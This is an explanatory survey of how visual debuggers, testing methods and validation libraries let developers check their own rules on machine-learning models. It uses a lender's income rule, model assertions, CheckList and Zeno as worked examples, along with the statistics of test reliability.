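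White-box tools are built for one type of model in both senses, although they are usually limited to a family of models. HeadVis works on many models because they all have attention heads, and LIT can display attention for any model whose wrapper returns it. Tools that rely on trained components, such as sparse autoencoders, work with even fewer models.

A lender that replaces a decision tree with a neural network can keep its black-box tools, as long as the new model returns a score for the same application form. If the lender switches to a language model that writes a paragraph about each applicant, it can't use ROC curves or residual plots until someone decides how to turn that paragraph into a number.

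## Which rules of their own can users add to a visual debugger?

The lender needs a tool that accepts its model, but it also wants to check its own requirements on every new version, for instance that a higher income must never lower a loan score. Most visual debuggers measure what their developers chose to measure, and the user has to compare the results with any requirement by eye.

### Fixed metrics and saved slices

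The What-If Tool offers a fixed list of metrics. For two-class models, it reports accuracy, false positives, false negatives, a confusion matrix and an ROC curve. For models with more classes, it reports only accuracy and a confusion matrix, and for numeric predictions, three averages of the error. A lender that loses far more on a large unpaid loan than on a small one can't add a metric for its total loss. Early users asked for custom metrics and fairness constraints, which Wexler and colleagues left to future work in their 2019 paper.

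Users can partly check their own rules by hand. They can tag records as "high priority" and view a separate confusion matrix for those, or raise one applicant's income in the editor and see whether the score falls. But the tool doesn't store the rules, so someone has to remember them and repeat the checks for every new model.

Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox combines several open-source libraries in one dashboard, including Fairlearn for comparing groups and DiCE for counterfactual examples. Its error analysis trains a decision tree to separate the inputs a model gets wrong from those it gets right, so some branches lead to slices with many errors. Users can save a branch, or any combination of filters, as a "cohort" and compare metrics across cohorts. In Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's cloud service, developers can also write target values into a configuration file, such as an accuracy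 of at least 85%, and receive a PDF scorecard that compares the model with them. But a target for overall accuracy is a weak rule, since the invented spam filter would meet this one with its 94% despite getting only 40% of the Portuguese emails right.

### RuleMatrix shows rules but doesn't accept them

RuleMatrix shows users rules extracted from a model but doesn't let them add their own. Ming and colleagues trained a neural network to predict diabetes from the medical records of 768 women, and the tool extracted 22 if-then rules that agreed with the network 91% of the time. The first rule predicts diabetes whenever blood glucose is above 176. A doctor might well agree with it, but can't enter it as a requirement and get a list of the patients for whom the network breaks it. Users can hide rules that cover few patients, filter the patients, and enter an invented patient to see which rule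 applies.

Filtering the data can still suggest a requirement for the model. Ming and colleagues narrowed the data to patients over 32 with no obvious signs either way, such as very high or low glucose. The network classified only 56% of the remaining 62 patients correctly. After they added 31 more training records drawn from this group and trained new networks, average accuracy on the test set rose from 72.4% to 75.5%, which is about six more of the 192 test patients classified correctly. A developer would want to keep checking this group in later versions, but Ming and colleagues describe no way to save the filter together with a required accuracy.

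In a user test, nine people answered 120 of 126 questions about the displayed rules correctly, which is good evidence that people can read the display. For 18 of the questions, participants had to choose which of four highlighted rules marked the cases where the network was most likely to be wrong. They got 17 right, but nobody had to find a weakness without such a shortlist. Two participants wanted a search function so they could check their own hypotheses against the rules.

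### Errudite's query language

Errudite, a tool for analysing the mistakes of models that process text, lets users write down a hypothesis. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) surveyed ten papers whose authors had sorted a model's mistakes by hand. The samples contained 50 to 200 mistakes, often less than 5% of the total, and the categories were vague. Errudite's query language describes a group of inputs precisely enough for a computer to find every member. For example, "long questions" becomes length(q) > 20.

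Wu and colleagues demonstrate the language on BiDAF, a neural network that answers questions by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. In a query, q stands for the question, c for the passage, g for the correct answer and p(m) for the answer of model m. Functions extract properties of these texts, such as ENT(g), which gives the type of entity in the correct answer, for example a person, a date or a number.

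When asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, BiDAF named John Debney, who had arranged the theme in 1996, instead of Murray Gold. Four of the ten people who later tried Errudite suspected that the model often falls for a distractor, meaning another name of the right type. A query can test this by adding one condition at a time:

| Condition added | In the query language | Answers exactly right |
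|---|---|---|
| None (all questions) | – | 68% |
| The correct answer is a name, date or number | ENT(g) != "" | 80% |
| The passage contains others of the same type | a comparison of two counts | 79% |
| The model's answer is of that type too | ENT(g) == ENT(p(m)) | 88% |
| The model's answer is completely wrong | f1(m) == 0 | 0% |

The last group contains 192 mistakes, or 5.7% of the total. The third row shows that BiDAF is almost as accurate when the passage contains distractors as it is on all questions of this kind, so looking only at the mistakes would make distractors seem a more serious weakness than they are.

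Wu and colleagues tested whether distractors caused the 192 mistakes by using a rewrite rule, which edits every input in a group the same way. Their rule replaced the model's wrong answer in each passage with "#". BiDAF then found the correct answer in 91 cases. In 56 it chose a different wrong answer, nearly always another distractor, and in 45 it selected the "#" that had replaced its original answer. Distractors therefore explain many of these mistakes, though they rarely mislead the model overall.

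A rewrite rule specifies how to change the input in a metamorphic test, but the user has to decide whether and how the output should change. If the rule replaces "Who" with "What person" in every question, a developer would expect the answers to stay the same and could look through the ones that changed.

Queries can also express some domain constraints without labels. A developer who thinks that every "who" question calls for a person could search for questions that start with "who" and were answered with something else. The developer would have to refine this query because it would also return some correct answers. For example, the answer to "Who won the match?" may be a team.

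Errudite lets users save the groups and rewrite rules they define and apply them to another model. It then shows the new error rates, but Wu and colleagues describe no way to set a required value, so users still have to judge whether a rate is acceptable.

Even with a precise query language, users can define the same category of mistake differently. Wu and colleagues asked their ten users to reproduce an error category from an earlier paper about BiDAF, answers with imprecise boundaries. One user included answers that were off by at most two words at either end, which covered 22.1% of the model's mistakes. Another required a high overlap with the correct answer, which covered 13.8%. Across all ten users, the share ranged from 13.8% to 45.2%, yet on average they rated their confidence in having matched the paper's definition at 4.8 out of 5. Written queries make these differences visible,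 whereas people who sort mistakes by hand may not notice that they are using different definitions.

### What practitioners wanted from Zeno

Zeno adds a missing feature, tests that pass or fail. Cabrera and colleagues designed it after interviewing 18 practitioners. Ten of them kept test sets, under names such as "golden test sets" and "regression tests", that were all roughly lists of expectations for different groups of inputs. For instance, a company that makes a voice assistant checked each release on inputs with common typing errors. One of the eight without such tests blamed the lack of a "really easy to set up system".

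Most ideas for tests came from people. Eleven practitioners made up their own inputs to probe a model. Twelve worked in teams that received users' complaints through customer service, but found them hard to reproduce because most were single cases or broad descriptions. At a voice-assistant company, anyone could enter an input and its expected output on an internal website, and the team tested new models on these examples. Fourteen practitioners had trouble explaining a model's performance to managers and other colleagues. One said management often based decisions on a single overall score, although different clients needed different trade-offs between false alarms and missed cases.

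These interviews led Cabrera and colleagues to divide Zeno into two parts. Developers write Python functions, and everyone else can work in a graphical interface. There are four types of function:

| Function | What it returns | Example for a transcription model |
|---|---|---|
| model | The model's output for each input | The text of each recording |
| metric | One number for a set of inputs | The average share of words transcribed wrongly |
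| distill | A new column of data about the inputs or outputs | The loudness of each recording |
| transform | Altered copies of the inputs | The same recordings at a lower volume |

Only the first two are required. A model function only has to return outputs, so it can call a neural network, a decision tree or a commercial service. Zeno runs the functions, stores the results and displays the inputs next to charts of every column. When it was published, Zeno could display six kinds of data and task, including images, audio and text, and developers could add others with a JavaScript function.

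A Zeno user who filters recordings by loudness might find that the model makes more mistakes on quiet ones. The user can save the quiet recordings as a slice, compare versions of the model on it, and add a behavioural unit test that requires an accuracy above 65%. Zeno highlights failing models in red and counts the newest model's failed tests. It also fits a straight line to each slice's results across versions and marks slices with a significant downward trend. A sudden drop in the newest version might not produce such a trend, but Zeno has a second marker for slices whose results vary a lot.

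### The four forms of rule in Zeno

Every behavioural unit test in Zeno requires one number, calculated on one slice, to stay within a range. All four forms of validation rule fit this pattern if a developer writes suitable functions:

| Form of rule | Example | Python functions | Set in the interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a slice metric | The spam filter must be at least 85% accurate on Portuguese emails | metric: accuracy; distill: language, if the data has no such column | Slice: Portuguese. Accuracy at least 85% |
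| Metamorphic test | Swapping a word for a synonym must not change the sentiment | transform: swap the word; metric: share of changed outputs | Slice: all reviews. Changed outputs at most 1% |
| Consistency rule | The camera model must detect every object that the laser model detects | distill: number of objects missed in each image; metric: average of that column | Slice: all images. Average equal to 0 |
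| Domain constraint | A higher income must not lower the loan score | transform: raise the income; metric: share of scores that fell | Slice: all applicants. Share equal to 0 |

Once the accuracy function exists, a user can write any number of rules of the first kind without code, as long as the data has the necessary columns. Each new rule of the other three kinds usually needs a new function. A non-programmer can then change the slice or the permitted range, but not how the function alters an income.

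The amount a transform adds can decide whether the test finds anything. For instance, the neural network in the What-If Tool's census example had a dip in its scores at small capital gains. A transform that added $20,000 to every capital gain would probably skip the dip and reveal no violation, while one that added $3,000 might reveal many. The developer should therefore try several amounts, though a pass still covers only those amounts.

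If the function averaged the change in score instead of counting the scores that fell, large increases for some applicants could hide decreases for others.

### Four case studies

Cabrera and colleagues tried Zeno with four people who were developing or auditing models. They helped each person set it up in advance, then held a one-hour session that began with 15 to 30 minutes of questions about the person's usual methods.

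One participant was developing a neural network that identifies types of smartphone screen to help people with impaired vision. While browsing some of the 10,000 test screenshots, the participant found new failures within seconds, and by filtering by class, confirmed a suspicion that the model did worse on rare types of screen. The participant also wanted Zeno to suggest slices, which it couldn't do.

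The second was auditing a network that looks for lesions in small sections of mammograms. It was 80% accurate, but the 6,635 images had almost no metadata, so there was little to slice by. On the advice of medical-imaging researchers, the participant used an existing software library to write dozens of distill functions that measured image properties. The model turned out to be much worse on dense tissue. A search through dozens of columns will turn up some patterns by chance, as with Slice Finder, but this one is plausible because radiologists also struggle with dense tissue. Many sections also showed only background, which distorted the overall accuracy. The participant had not found these problems with earlier scripts.

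In the third session, the participant examined a decision tree that used several microphones to work out which way a person was facing as they spoke, so that the right smart speaker could respond. The participant had made 11,520 recordings in different set-ups and already knew that the model worked well at up to three metres but poorly at five. Zeno's charts quickly confirmed this, and its pictures of the sound suggested that weaker signals might be the reason.

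The fourth participant, a researcher without a technical background, studied two million pairs of prompts and images from the image generator Stable Diffusion. In the images for prompts containing "scientist", everyone was male. The participant saw dozens of examples, so the pattern was less likely to be an accident. But real users wrote the prompts, and some may have asked for a man, so a stricter check would leave out prompts that mention gender.

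The sessions support the claim that one tool can work with very different models. They are weak evidence about user-defined rules, because none of the four accounts describes a participant writing a behavioural unit test. All four models were at an early stage, and Cabrera and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study longer-term use, when saved tests should be most useful.

### How reliable is "accuracy above 70%"?

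The toy rule in the Zeno paper requires a classifier to be more than 70% accurate on dogs with pointy ears. Suppose its true accuracy, measured on an unlimited supply of such pictures, would be 72%. It should pass, but the measured accuracy depends on which pictures happen to be in the slice. The typical size of this random variation, the standard error, is

√(0.72 × 0.28 / n)

where n is the number of pictures. With 100 pictures it is 4.5 percentage points, more than twice the model's two-point margin. With 2,000 it is one point. The binomial distribution gives the chance of a wrong result, both for this model and for one whose true accuracy is 68%:

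| Pictures in the slice | A 72% model fails | A 68% model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 30% |
| 500 | 17% | 16% |
| 2,000 | 2.5% | 2.6% |

To reduce the rate of the first kind of mistake to 5%, the developer would need about 1,400 pictures. Fewer are needed when the model's true accuracy is further from the threshold. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would fail a 100-picture check only about 1% of the time.

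The developer needs to test the model on new pictures. The saved slice contains the same pictures every time, so a model that failed through bad luck will fail again on a rerun unless its outputs vary from run to run.

Users can also lower the threshold to allow for chance. If the rule for 100 pictures requires more than 61%, a model with a true accuracy of 70% will fail only about 3% of the time, but one with a true accuracy of 65% will pass 77% of the time. Using more data is the only way to reduce both kinds of mistake.

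The problem grows with the number of rules. If each of 40 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87

If a model's true accuracy were 72% on each of 40 slices of 100 pictures, about 15 tests would fail even though the model meets every requirement. One chatbot developer told Cabrera and colleagues that their test set had grown so large that a limit of fewer than five failures made progress "super hard". Those failures may have been real, but small slices alone could have caused enough failures to exceed the limit.

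Developers can limit false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before each test reports a failure. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 40 tests at about 5%, each test needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.125%, which again requires more data or causes more missed faults. Real slices often overlap, so their results are not independent and the exact figures will differ. Zeno's tests compare the measured value directly with the limit, and Cabrera and colleagues describe no allowance for chance.

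If a rule allows no violations, as with the lender's income rule, one counterexample proves that the model breaks it, so the test needn't allow for chance. A pass is less informative, because the model may still break the rule for applicants nobody tested.

### What became of Zeno

Cabrera and colleagues presented Zeno at a conference in April 2023. They archived its code on 5 October that year, and a notice on the repository directs users to a successor, Zeno Hub. Carnegie Mellon University slides from October 2023 describe Zeno Hub as a platform for evaluating generative AI, with questions such as whether a summary is factually accurate or reveals sensitive information.

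In the original Zeno, users supplied a function that ran the model. With the September 2023 version of the Python client for Zeno Hub, they instead upload a table of data and a table of finished outputs. They define a metric by giving a name, a type and the columns to use, not by writing a function. This simplifies set-up, but the client has no equivalent of the transform function. To check the lender's income rule, a developer would have to alter the applications, run the model and compare the scores outside Zeno Hub, then upload the result as a column.

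The setup notes for Zeno Hub recommend the hosted version. People can also run it on their own computers, but they first have to email the team for some of the settings. The client's release list, Zeno (2023), shows 17 versions in just over four months, the last on 3 January 2024. A company that relied on Zeno for its regression tests would therefore have had to move them to a different system within months, and then depend on a client that received no further releases.

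### Why do so few tools support users' rules?

The table compares the five tools. "By eye" means that the tool displays the relevant information but the user has to notice a violation.

| Tool | Threshold on a slice metric | Metamorphic test | Consistency rule | Domain constraint | Who can write rules | Saved and rerun? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What-If Tool | By eye | By eye, one edited record at a time | No | By eye | Nobody | No |
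| Responsible AI Toolbox | Slices by eye; targets for overall metrics in Azure | By eye | No | By eye | Developers, in a configuration file | Slices and targets |
| RuleMatrix | By eye | No | No | By eye, in the extracted rules | Nobody | No |
| Errudite | Group and error rate, but no required value | Rewrite rule, but no required response | Some, as queries | Some, as queries | People who learn the query language | Yes, but without a pass or fail |
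| Zeno (original) | Yes | Yes, with code | Yes, with code | Yes, with code | Anyone for slices and limits; developers for functions | Yes |

Most of these visual debuggers therefore give users little help with their own rules, but Zeno is a clear exception.

Designers may have neglected rules because exploring a model and testing it are different jobs. A person exploring doesn't yet know what is wrong, so a tool that quickly shows many views is more useful than one that needs requirements first. Wexler and colleagues built the What-If Tool for exploration, and both production bugs they report were found because someone noticed an unexpected pattern. But work done while exploring can be reused for testing. In Zeno, the filter a user sets while exploring becomes the slice for a test, and the user only has to add a number. So although the difference between the jobs may explain the neglect,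 it is a weaker reason for a tool to lack rules.

The need for code is harder to remove. A tool can offer a menu of common metrics, but the menu can't include every way a lender might want to alter an application. Errudite's query language handles many kinds of queries about text, and its users rated it 4.8 out of 5 for usefulness. They gave rewrite rules only 3.6, and a few worried that the edits would have unintended side effects. Wexler and colleagues wanted people to test hypotheses with as little code as possible and at first hoped to reach journalists and activists. They ended up with a more technical audience because users needed a trained model and a dataset. Writing a short Python function may not be much of a barrier for such users, and the mammogram auditor wrote dozens of them.

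Knowing what to require is often the hardest part of adding a rule. Cabrera and colleagues note that teams often develop models without clear requirements or a good understanding of the product that will use them. Even with a published description to work from, Errudite's ten users produced groups of very different sizes. A better interface can make requirements easier to record, but someone still has to decide what counts as wrong, such as whether an answer can be two words too long.

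This can't be the whole explanation, because ten of the 18 practitioners had already decided on enough requirements to build test sets. They checked those requirements with their own scripts and websites, not in a visual debugger.

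## How are users' rules checked in code, without a visual tool?

A script can check any rule a developer can write as a function. Nobody has to look at a chart, so a company can run the same checks on every new version of a model, or on every input the model receives in use. The developer still has to decide which inputs to check and what to do when a check fails.

### Model assertions

The sensor-agreement rule for self-driving cars fits into three lines of Python:

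```python
def missed_by_camera(laser_boxes, camera_boxes):
    return sum(1 for box in laser_boxes
               if not any(overlaps(box, other) for other in camera_boxes))
```

A box is the outline that a model draws around an object. The severity score in this example is the number of laser boxes without a match. It doesn't have to be a probability, because Kang and colleagues' methods use only the order of the scores. The function counts only unmatched laser boxes, so a pedestrian whom the camera model detects and the laser model misses adds nothing to the score. A developer would need a second function to catch that case.

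To notice a car that flickers in and out of a video, an assertion has to compare several frames, so it takes a list of recent frames and a list of the model's recent outputs. Kang and colleagues' Python library, OMG, can generate this kind of assertion from three things:

- a function that identifies which outputs belong to the same object
- a function that lists the attributes that should stay the same, such as the class "car"
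- a time limit, within which an object may appear or disappear only once

With a limit of one second, the assertion flags a car that vanishes for a single frame. For television news, the library can check that a face keeps the same name, gender and hair colour throughout a scene. For ECGs, which record the heart's electrical activity, the model's diagnosis must not switch to another and back within 30 seconds. This rule comes from a European guideline that requires at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder.

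Kang and colleagues say a program can log flagged outputs or respond to them while the model is running, for instance by shutting down an autopilot. Some errors they found in street video were among the model's most confident 6% of detections, so a monitor that flags only low-confidence detections would have missed them. They did not thoroughly test how much the checks would slow down a system that has to react quickly, such as a car.

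Flagged outputs can also help a developer choose which data to pay people to label. Kang and colleagues' selection algorithm first picks flagged cases at random. After each round of labelling and retraining, it favours assertions whose alarms have become rarer, and severe cases within each assertion. This assumes that fewer alarms mean a better model. But a detector that never reports a car would also trigger no flicker alarms, so the developer still has to measure accuracy.

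The third use is to create training labels without human work. When an object's attribute changes, OMG proposes the most common value of that attribute for the object. For a car that vanishes for one frame, a developer can supply a function that averages its position in the frames before and after.

### Tests on video, driving, news and heart data

Kang and colleagues wrote six assertions. For each one, they took 50 random cases it had flagged and checked by hand whether the model had really made an error. The line counts for the assertions include helper functions.

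| Assertion | Data | Lines of code | Flagged cases with a model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, gender and hair colour stay the same within a scene | Television news | 39 | 100% |
| The diagnosis doesn't switch back and forth within 30 seconds | ECGs | 50 | 100% |
| A vehicle doesn't vanish briefly | Street video | 60 | 96% |
| A vehicle doesn't appear only briefly | Street video | 35 | 88% |
| Three vehicles don't overlap heavily | Street video, driving | 28 | 100% |
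| Laser and camera models agree | Driving | 28 | 98% |

With samples of 50, even a perfect result is compatible with a true figure of about 94%. The test of the news assertion was also easy, because the research lab that supplied the 50 hours of footage already knew the footage was problematic.

The savings in labelling varied. On street video, the selection algorithm reached a target accuracy with 40% fewer labels than choosing cases at random or choosing those the model was least certain about, averaged over only two runs. On the ECGs, which had only one assertion, it did about as well as choosing the least certain cases.

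Automatic labels also helped most on street video. Training on 1,000 automatically labelled frames raised the detector's score on the usual object-detection scale from 34.4 to 49.9, which Kang and colleagues report as a 46% relative improvement. The detector had previously been trained only on still photographs, so it probably had a lot to gain from any training on this video. The driving model improved from 10.6 to 14.1, and accuracy on the ECGs rose only from 70.7% to 72.1%.

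### Errors that no assertion covers

The percentages in the table are the assertions' precision, the share of alarms that point to a real error. Precision doesn't measure recall, the share of all errors that set off an alarm, so a single assertion could have perfect precision and still miss almost all errors.

Kang and colleagues measured recall only in a small test on human labels. They paid Scale AI, a labelling company, to mark the vehicles in 1,000 frames of street video, and received 469 boxes. They checked the boxes by hand and found 32 with the wrong class. An assertion that the same vehicle must have the same label in every frame caught four of these, a recall of 12.5%.

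Consistency rules miss errors that don't vary between frames. If someone labels a van as a truck in every frame, the labels agree with each other. Similarly, a check for flickering won't flag a car that the model never detects. Some assertions also can't be used on some datasets, such as the driving dataset, which had too few frames per second (two) to check for flickering.

To estimate recall, a developer has to label a random sample that includes outputs no assertion flagged. This requires some of the labelling that assertions are meant to save, but without it, the developer can't tell whether the assertions flag few outputs because the model is good or because the rules are poor.

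### CheckList's three types of test

Model assertions check whatever inputs arrive, and these may rarely include the cases a developer worries about. CheckList, the method for testing language models that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, creates such cases. It has three types of test, shown here with the failure rates of Google's commercial sentiment model in late 2019:

| Type | Example | Requirement | Failures |
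|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality test | "I didn't love the food." | The rating must be negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance test | Replace one place name with another | The rating must stay the same | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation test | Add "You are lame." | The rating must not become more positive | 34.6% |

Minimum functionality tests need labels, but one label can cover thousands of examples. For example, a developer writes a template with gaps for a negation, a positive verb and a thing. With ten options for each gap, the template yields 1,000 sentences, all of which should be negative. The other two types are metamorphic tests, which need no labels. Both ignore changes of up to 0.1 in the model's score, so trivial fluctuations don't count as failures.

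These simple sentences revealed weaknesses that ordinary test data had not. One research model was 91.5% accurate on film reviews that contained a negation, yet failed 84.8% of tests such as "I thought I would dislike that plane, but I didn't." Companies have long since replaced the models tested, but the method is still in use. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's alterations, such as typing errors and synonyms, for large language models. Robustness Gym, a Python toolkit from 2021, combined altered inputs, slices, ready-made test sets and adversarial attacks, which search for inputs that cause a model to make mistakes.

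Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether CheckList helps people. They gave 18 participants with experience in language processing two hours to test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Six worked without guidance. Another six received a list of capabilities to test, such as negation and the order of events, and the last six also got software for templates. The table gives averages per person:

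| | No guidance | List only | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Bugs worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came with the list, which is short enough to fit on a sheet of paper. The templates multiplied the number of examples, but with six people per group, the further gain in bugs found is small enough to be chance. Participants rated the severity of their own findings, though the totals barely changed when someone else re-rated them. Participants wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the study doesn't show how well people write the other two types.

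The Microsoft team behind a commercial sentiment model tested it with CheckList in a session of about five hours. They thought of roughly 30 tests, including one for hashtags such as "#IHateYou", and implemented about 20 with the researchers' help. They found many unknown bugs, even though they and their customers had already tested the model extensively.

Passing the tests is weaker evidence than failing them. The commercial models correctly rated sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues warn that this only means the models were not unfair enough to fail such a simple test.

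### Testing the income rule on 1,000 pairs

A metamorphic test for the lender's income rule is also short:

```python
def broken_pairs(model, applicants):
    broken = []
    for a in applicants:
        b = dict(a, income=a["income"] + random.uniform(100, 50_000))
        if model(b) < model(a):
            broken.append((a, b))
    return broken
```

For every applicant, the function makes a copy whose income is between $100 and $50,000 higher. It runs the model on both versions and keeps the pair if the score falls. The developer can then study each pair that breaks the rule.

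If there are no broken pairs, the conclusion depends on chance. Let p be the share of all the pairs the function could generate that break the rule. The probability that 1,000 random pairs include none of them is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

| Share of pairs that break the rule | Chance of finding none in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% |
| 0.3% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 90% |

Zero violations are therefore good evidence that the rule fails for fewer than about three pairs in 1,000. For a lender with 200,000 applicants, almost 600 people's scores could still fall after such a raise. As with a transform in Zeno, a pass covers only raises of the sizes tested, and it provides little evidence about next year's applicants if their incomes are much higher.

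Sharma and Wehrheim show how often random tests miss violations. They trained 90 models with nine learning algorithms on ten datasets and tested each for weak monotonicity in several features at once. In property-based testing, a developer states a property and a library generates inputs that might break it. One such library, Hypothesis, found violations in 42 of the 90 models with a limit of 1,000 tests per model. Adaptive random testing, which spreads the pairs of test inputs out as widely as possible, found them in 58. Sharma and Wehrheim's own method, which searches a decision tree that imitates the model, found them in 68.

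So at least 26 of the 48 models that passed the property-based test broke the rule. But the method that searches a tree also missed nine models that random testing caught, all from two datasets on which the models were inaccurate.

One of the nine algorithms, LightGBM, can enforce monotonicity during training, but Sharma and Wehrheim found violations in two of the ten LightGBM models. Neither form of random testing detected them. A developer who relies on such a guarantee should still test the trained model.

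### Proving the rule

For some models, a developer can prove that no violation exists. Sharma and Wehrheim's small loan tree has only four possible outcomes:

| Contract length | Income | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | Under $30,000 | None |
| Under 10 | $30,000 or more | High |
| 10 or more | Under $50,000 | Medium |
| 10 or more | $50,000 or more | High |

As income rises, the loan changes from none to high for a contract length under 10, and from medium to high for longer contracts. The loan never shrinks, so the tree satisfies the income rule for every possible applicant, tested or not.

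Larger trees have too many cases to check by hand. One that Sharma and Wehrheim trained on census data has 4,673 nodes. They translate a tree into logical formulas and pass these to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. The conditions describe a violation, in which two applicants differ only in the relevant feature and the one with the higher value gets the smaller loan. If Z3 finds that the conditions can't all be true, this proves that the tree follows the rule. If they can, Z3 returns an example of a violation, as it does for the rule that a longer contract must not reduce the loan.

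A linear model is even easier to check. If income enters the score only once, multiplied by a fixed weight, the model satisfies the rule exactly when that weight isn't negative.

Neural networks are much harder to verify. Kang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the largest networks anyone had verified were orders of magnitude smaller than the ones they used. A proof about a simpler imitation of a model doesn't carry over to the original. In seven of Sharma and Wehrheim's 90 cases, the tree imitating the model contained no violation, so their method stopped without showing anything about the model itself.

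Formal verification also requires an exact rule, and for many tasks nobody can write one. A lender can specify that "a higher income must not lower the score", but nobody can define "detect every pedestrian" as precisely, because people sometimes disagree about what a picture shows.

### Checks on data and checks on behaviour

A proof about the loan model assumes that applications reach the model intact. If another program records an annual income of $40,000 as $40, the model may give the applicant a low score even though it satisfies every rule.

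Data-validation libraries look for this kind of fault. They check a table against a schema, which lists the columns and the type of value each should contain, and against other conditions, such as a permitted range for age. DQX, a library from the data company Databricks, has built-in rules for single rows and whole datasets. According to Databricks Labs' *Quality Checks*, users can add their own rules in Python or SQL, the standard language for database queries.

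Some data checks test the relationship between columns. UBC DSCI's *Python Data Validation*, a page from a university course, uses the library Deepchecks to limit how well any single column may predict the label. A column that predicts it almost perfectly may contain information that reveals the label. For example, loan records used to predict default might include a column for debt collectors' letters sent after the default.

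Either kind of check can pass while the other fails. A data check examines the input x, and sometimes the label, but not the model's output y, so it can't detect a model that lowers an applicant's score when their correctly recorded income rises. The income test compares two versions of the same record, so if incomes are in the wrong unit, both versions contain the error and the test can't detect it. Some rules cover both the data and the model. For example, if a fraud model that normally flags 5% of payments suddenly flags 20%, either the payments or the model may have changed.

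### Adding a rule to a library

With a library, developers don't have to write their own code to run checks and report the results. Deepchecks, according to PyPI, is a package for validating both models and data. A custom check in Deepchecks is a Python class with a return value, a display and, optionally, a condition that decides whether the check passes.

Deepchecks' *Custom Check Templates* provides outlines that users fill in with their own code. The code receives both the dataset and the model, so it can change incomes and run the model again. In the template for a single dataset, it returns the share of rows that failed and their positions in the table. The default condition passes if that share is below 1%.

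That default is wrong for the lender's rule, since nine violations in 1,000 would pass. If the limit were set to zero, the check would always fail, because no share can be below zero. The developer has to rewrite the condition so that it passes only if the share equals zero.

Another template, meant for checks on the model alone, contains a bug. It lets the developer set a minimum score and puts that number in the condition's name, but the code always compares the score with 1. A developer who copies the template and sets the minimum to 5 gets a check named "score is more than 5" that passes a model scoring 2. A new rule is therefore worth testing on a model that ought to fail it.

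Deepchecks may also no longer be a safe long-term choice. In November 2026, the software directory Enterprise DNA listed Deepchecks' latest release as December 2024 and counted 320 days since the last change to its code.

Evidently is a similar library in active development. Version 0.7.23, released in September 2026, has more than 100 built-in metrics for data, classifiers, numeric predictions and text. Evidently's *Custom Metric* explains how to add another. The developer writes a function that calculates a value from a dataset, and can add a chart and a default test, such as "equal to 0".

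In the documented example, the function receives the current data and an optional reference dataset, but not the model. So, as with Zeno Hub, the lender would have to run the income test beforehand and store both scores as columns. A custom metric could then count the rows where the second score is lower, and the test would require a count of 0.

Evidently can also generate test conditions from a reference dataset. This is a convenient way to detect change, but it doesn't replace a requirement. If 2% of applicants in the reference data lose points after a raise, a test based on that data will accept about 2% in future data.

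### Why many criteria remain unwritten

Teams don't necessarily use such libraries to record what they expect. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. They asked how the teams monitor models in use and had them describe past incidents.

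In two of the seven sessions, one with a bank and one with an online retailer, teams had written domain knowledge as explicit assertions. Some checked the data, for instance that a customer's age was in a plausible range. Others checked the model's predictions, such as the share of cases it classified as positive. A stable share is only a rough sign that the model is working well, because the model could flag the right number of customers but the wrong ones.

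In five sessions, including the one with the retailer, teams also relied on people to notice when something looked wrong. One participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," and others learned of faults from angry phone calls.

One reason is that the knowledge behind the rules is hard to collect. Analysts and product managers may recognise a bad output without having a rule for it, so someone has to interview them and decide which of many situations deserve a check. Some teams wanted to write more detailed rules for how a model should behave in particular scenarios but had not yet done so.

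People also disagree about what is correct, and nobody can write the assertion until they agree. If 10% of customers belong to the positive class, a data scientist may be satisfied with a model that predicts 10%. A manager may care more about how many customers the company acts on, which also depends on the threshold.

Even a rule that everyone accepts can cause false alarms, because a holiday or a sales campaign can shift a model's predictions when nothing is wrong. One team reduced false alarms by responding only when several signals changed together, such as a rise in missing values and a change in predictions.

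Seven sessions are too few to show how common these practices are, and Leest and colleagues did not inspect the teams' dashboards or alerts. But they cite a survey in which 77% of respondents had either no monitoring tools or only ones they had built themselves.

### When a rule fails

Developers miss a visual tool most when a check fails and they have to find out why. Evidently shows a custom metric as a single number unless the developer also writes a chart. The Deepchecks template displays the first five failing rows, which may differ from the other failing rows if the table is sorted by date or region. Deepchecks' *Creating a Custom Check* also warns that a check without a display prints "Nothing found" even when it has calculated a result, which a hurried reader could mistake for a lack of violations.

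Sometimes the error is in the rule's own code. Kang and colleagues inspected 50 alarms about vehicles that appeared only briefly. The model was wrong in 44, and in the other six the error came from the function that matched vehicles between frames. Someone had to look at the video to tell the two kinds of error apart.

In other cases, the cause is outside the model. One participant told Leest and colleagues of "a pretty busy two weeks" spent tracing a rise in false alarms to a changed setting in the code that imported the data. A team with a diagram of its data processing quickly found the filter that was removing too many records. Another team compared customer groups after its predictions shifted. All the groups had changed, but in different ways, which suggested an internal fault. The cause was an outage in a system that supplied data to the model.

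Developers can make such comparisons in code too, but they have to think of each one and write it. For the income rule, it may be quicker to load the failing applicants into a visual debugger, where a partial dependence plot would show the incomes at which the score falls.

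## How are rules checked for language models and agents?

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with a language model that writes each applicant a letter explaining the decision. The developer can't fill in a confusion matrix for the letters, because thousands of different ones would be acceptable and nobody has written down a correct one to compare them with. Many of the lender's requirements also exist only in words, such as the requirement that a letter be polite and give the real reason for a refusal.

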